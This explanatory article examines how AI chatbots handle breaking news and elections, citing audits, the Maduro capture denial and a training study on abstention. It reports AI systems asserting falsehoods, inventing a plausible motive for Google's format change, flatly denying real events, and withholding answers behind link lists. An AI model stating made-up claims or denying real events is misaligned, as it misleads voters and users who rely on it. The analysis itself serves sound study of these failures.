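A rule against guessing wouldn't have prevented that mistake, because ChatGPT had a source but needed a better one. The same applies to false stories that people plant deliberately. In late October the monitoring company NewsGuard found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated an unfounded allegation against a Texas Senate candidate, which had spread through a video probably altered with AI. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft blamed the earlier reply on a shortage of reliable information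 at the time, which ISD calls a data void.

In NewsGuard's wider monitoring, ten leading chatbots gave false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The monitoring mainly covers falsehoods already in circulation, so the rise isn't evidence that the models were inventing more false claims themselves.

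### Withholding the answer

Some companies responded to such errors by having their products write less. Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides after the Post contacted it. From about 2 February 2026, Google AI replaced its written summaries with lists of links for many queries. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes the change as more pronounced for elections. Google AI can't make up a candidate when it only lists links, but users have to find the answer themselves, and the lists didn't consistently direct them to official state websites. The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that fewer than half of nearly 1,000 replies from Google AI and ChatGPT sent people to those websites.

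When the researchers asked Google AI why its format had changed, it cited accuracy, fewer hallucinations and making AI search more profitable. That reply is weak evidence of Google's reasons, because a model has no access to the company's private decisions and can make up a plausible motive as easily as it can make up a plausible election result.

The audits took place before polling day, so they tested questions about candidates, polls and procedures, not about who had won. Results are a harder test of the cutoff because no training data can contain them on election night. In 2024 OpenAI avoided this problem by having ChatGPT send people to outlets such as the Associated Press and Reuters. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability* reports that ChatGPT redirected roughly two million queries about results on election day and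 the day after. This works well for an election because its date is known years ahead, but no company could have prepared the same redirect for Maduro's capture.

Before the 2026 vote, people also asked who was winning. IFPG found that all the chatbots it tested commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Tim Chambers, whose firm conducted the research, told NPR that this was "very troubling" because people can manipulate the markets, which are often wrong. That is a fair objection to relying on the markets alone, but a reply with the odds, the market's name and a note that voting hasn't finished is a labelled forecast, which is much better than a named winner.

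### How a rule against invention can produce a denial

A model trained not to make up events can reject real ones, as ChatGPT did when it told Wired that American forces had not captured Maduro. Synapse's training data shows how this could happen.

The pairs about events from 2030 to 2035 that the researchers didn't insert teach the model to reply that it has no record of them. These events are all fictional, so if the model went further and concluded that unfamiliar events didn't happen, no unfamiliar event in training would prove it wrong.

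The training discourages some denials. For some questions about the inserted disasters, the dispreferred answer reasons about the date and place and then concludes that no such disaster occurred. But those examples only teach the model not to deny events it has learned about. The model can't distinguish a real event that happens after the update from the fictional events it was trained to say it has no record of.

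Suppose a model gets 100 questions about events it has no record of. In training, all 100 events are fictional, so denying that they happened is never wrong. On the morning after a major news story, perhaps 90 of the 100 questions are about real events, so denying them all is wrong 90 times. The model can't detect this change from its training data.

A date would help. Synapse's preferred answer for an event after the stated cutoff is that the model can't answer, which would have been the right response about Maduro. But people who ask about breaking news, such as why American forces captured Maduro, rarely include the date, which in this case was 3 January 2026. If the model doesn't have or use the current date, it may place the event within the period its data covers, where the missing record looks like evidence that the event never took place.

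This mechanism is possible but hasn't been established as the cause. ChatGPT's denial predates the publication of Synapse, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* traced the failure to a search that never ran. But the missing search doesn't explain why ChatGPT rejected the claim outright instead of saying that it didn't know.

A model can also deny an ordinary fact that it has no data on. In early 2024, election officials and researchers used the programming interfaces of five models to ask where people could vote in the Philadelphia ZIP code 19121. According to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024), Gemini replied, "There is no voting precinct in the United States with the code 19121." That may be literally true, since ZIP codes identify postal areas, not precincts, but it could convince a resident that there was nowhere to vote.

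Abstention scores may hide flat denials that an event happened. One of the Synapse researchers marked the ParallelAbstain answers by hand, and the study doesn't count these denials separately from admissions of ignorance. The difference matters for a real coup or earthquake, though hardly for a fictional typhoon.

Developers could add the missing examples to the training data, using real events from after the model's cutoff and keeping their outcomes out of its training. Each example would pair a preferred answer that leaves the question open with a dispreferred one that denies the event. Anthropic seeks the same behaviour through the prompt, by instructing the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after its cutoff.

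ChatGPT's correct answer about Maduro two days later suggests that search would settle most of these cases if the model used it before contradicting the user. In the first minutes after an event, however, a search may find nothing or only rumours. The model should then say that it found no confirmation and when it searched, because an empty result that early is almost as uninformative as a gap in the training data.
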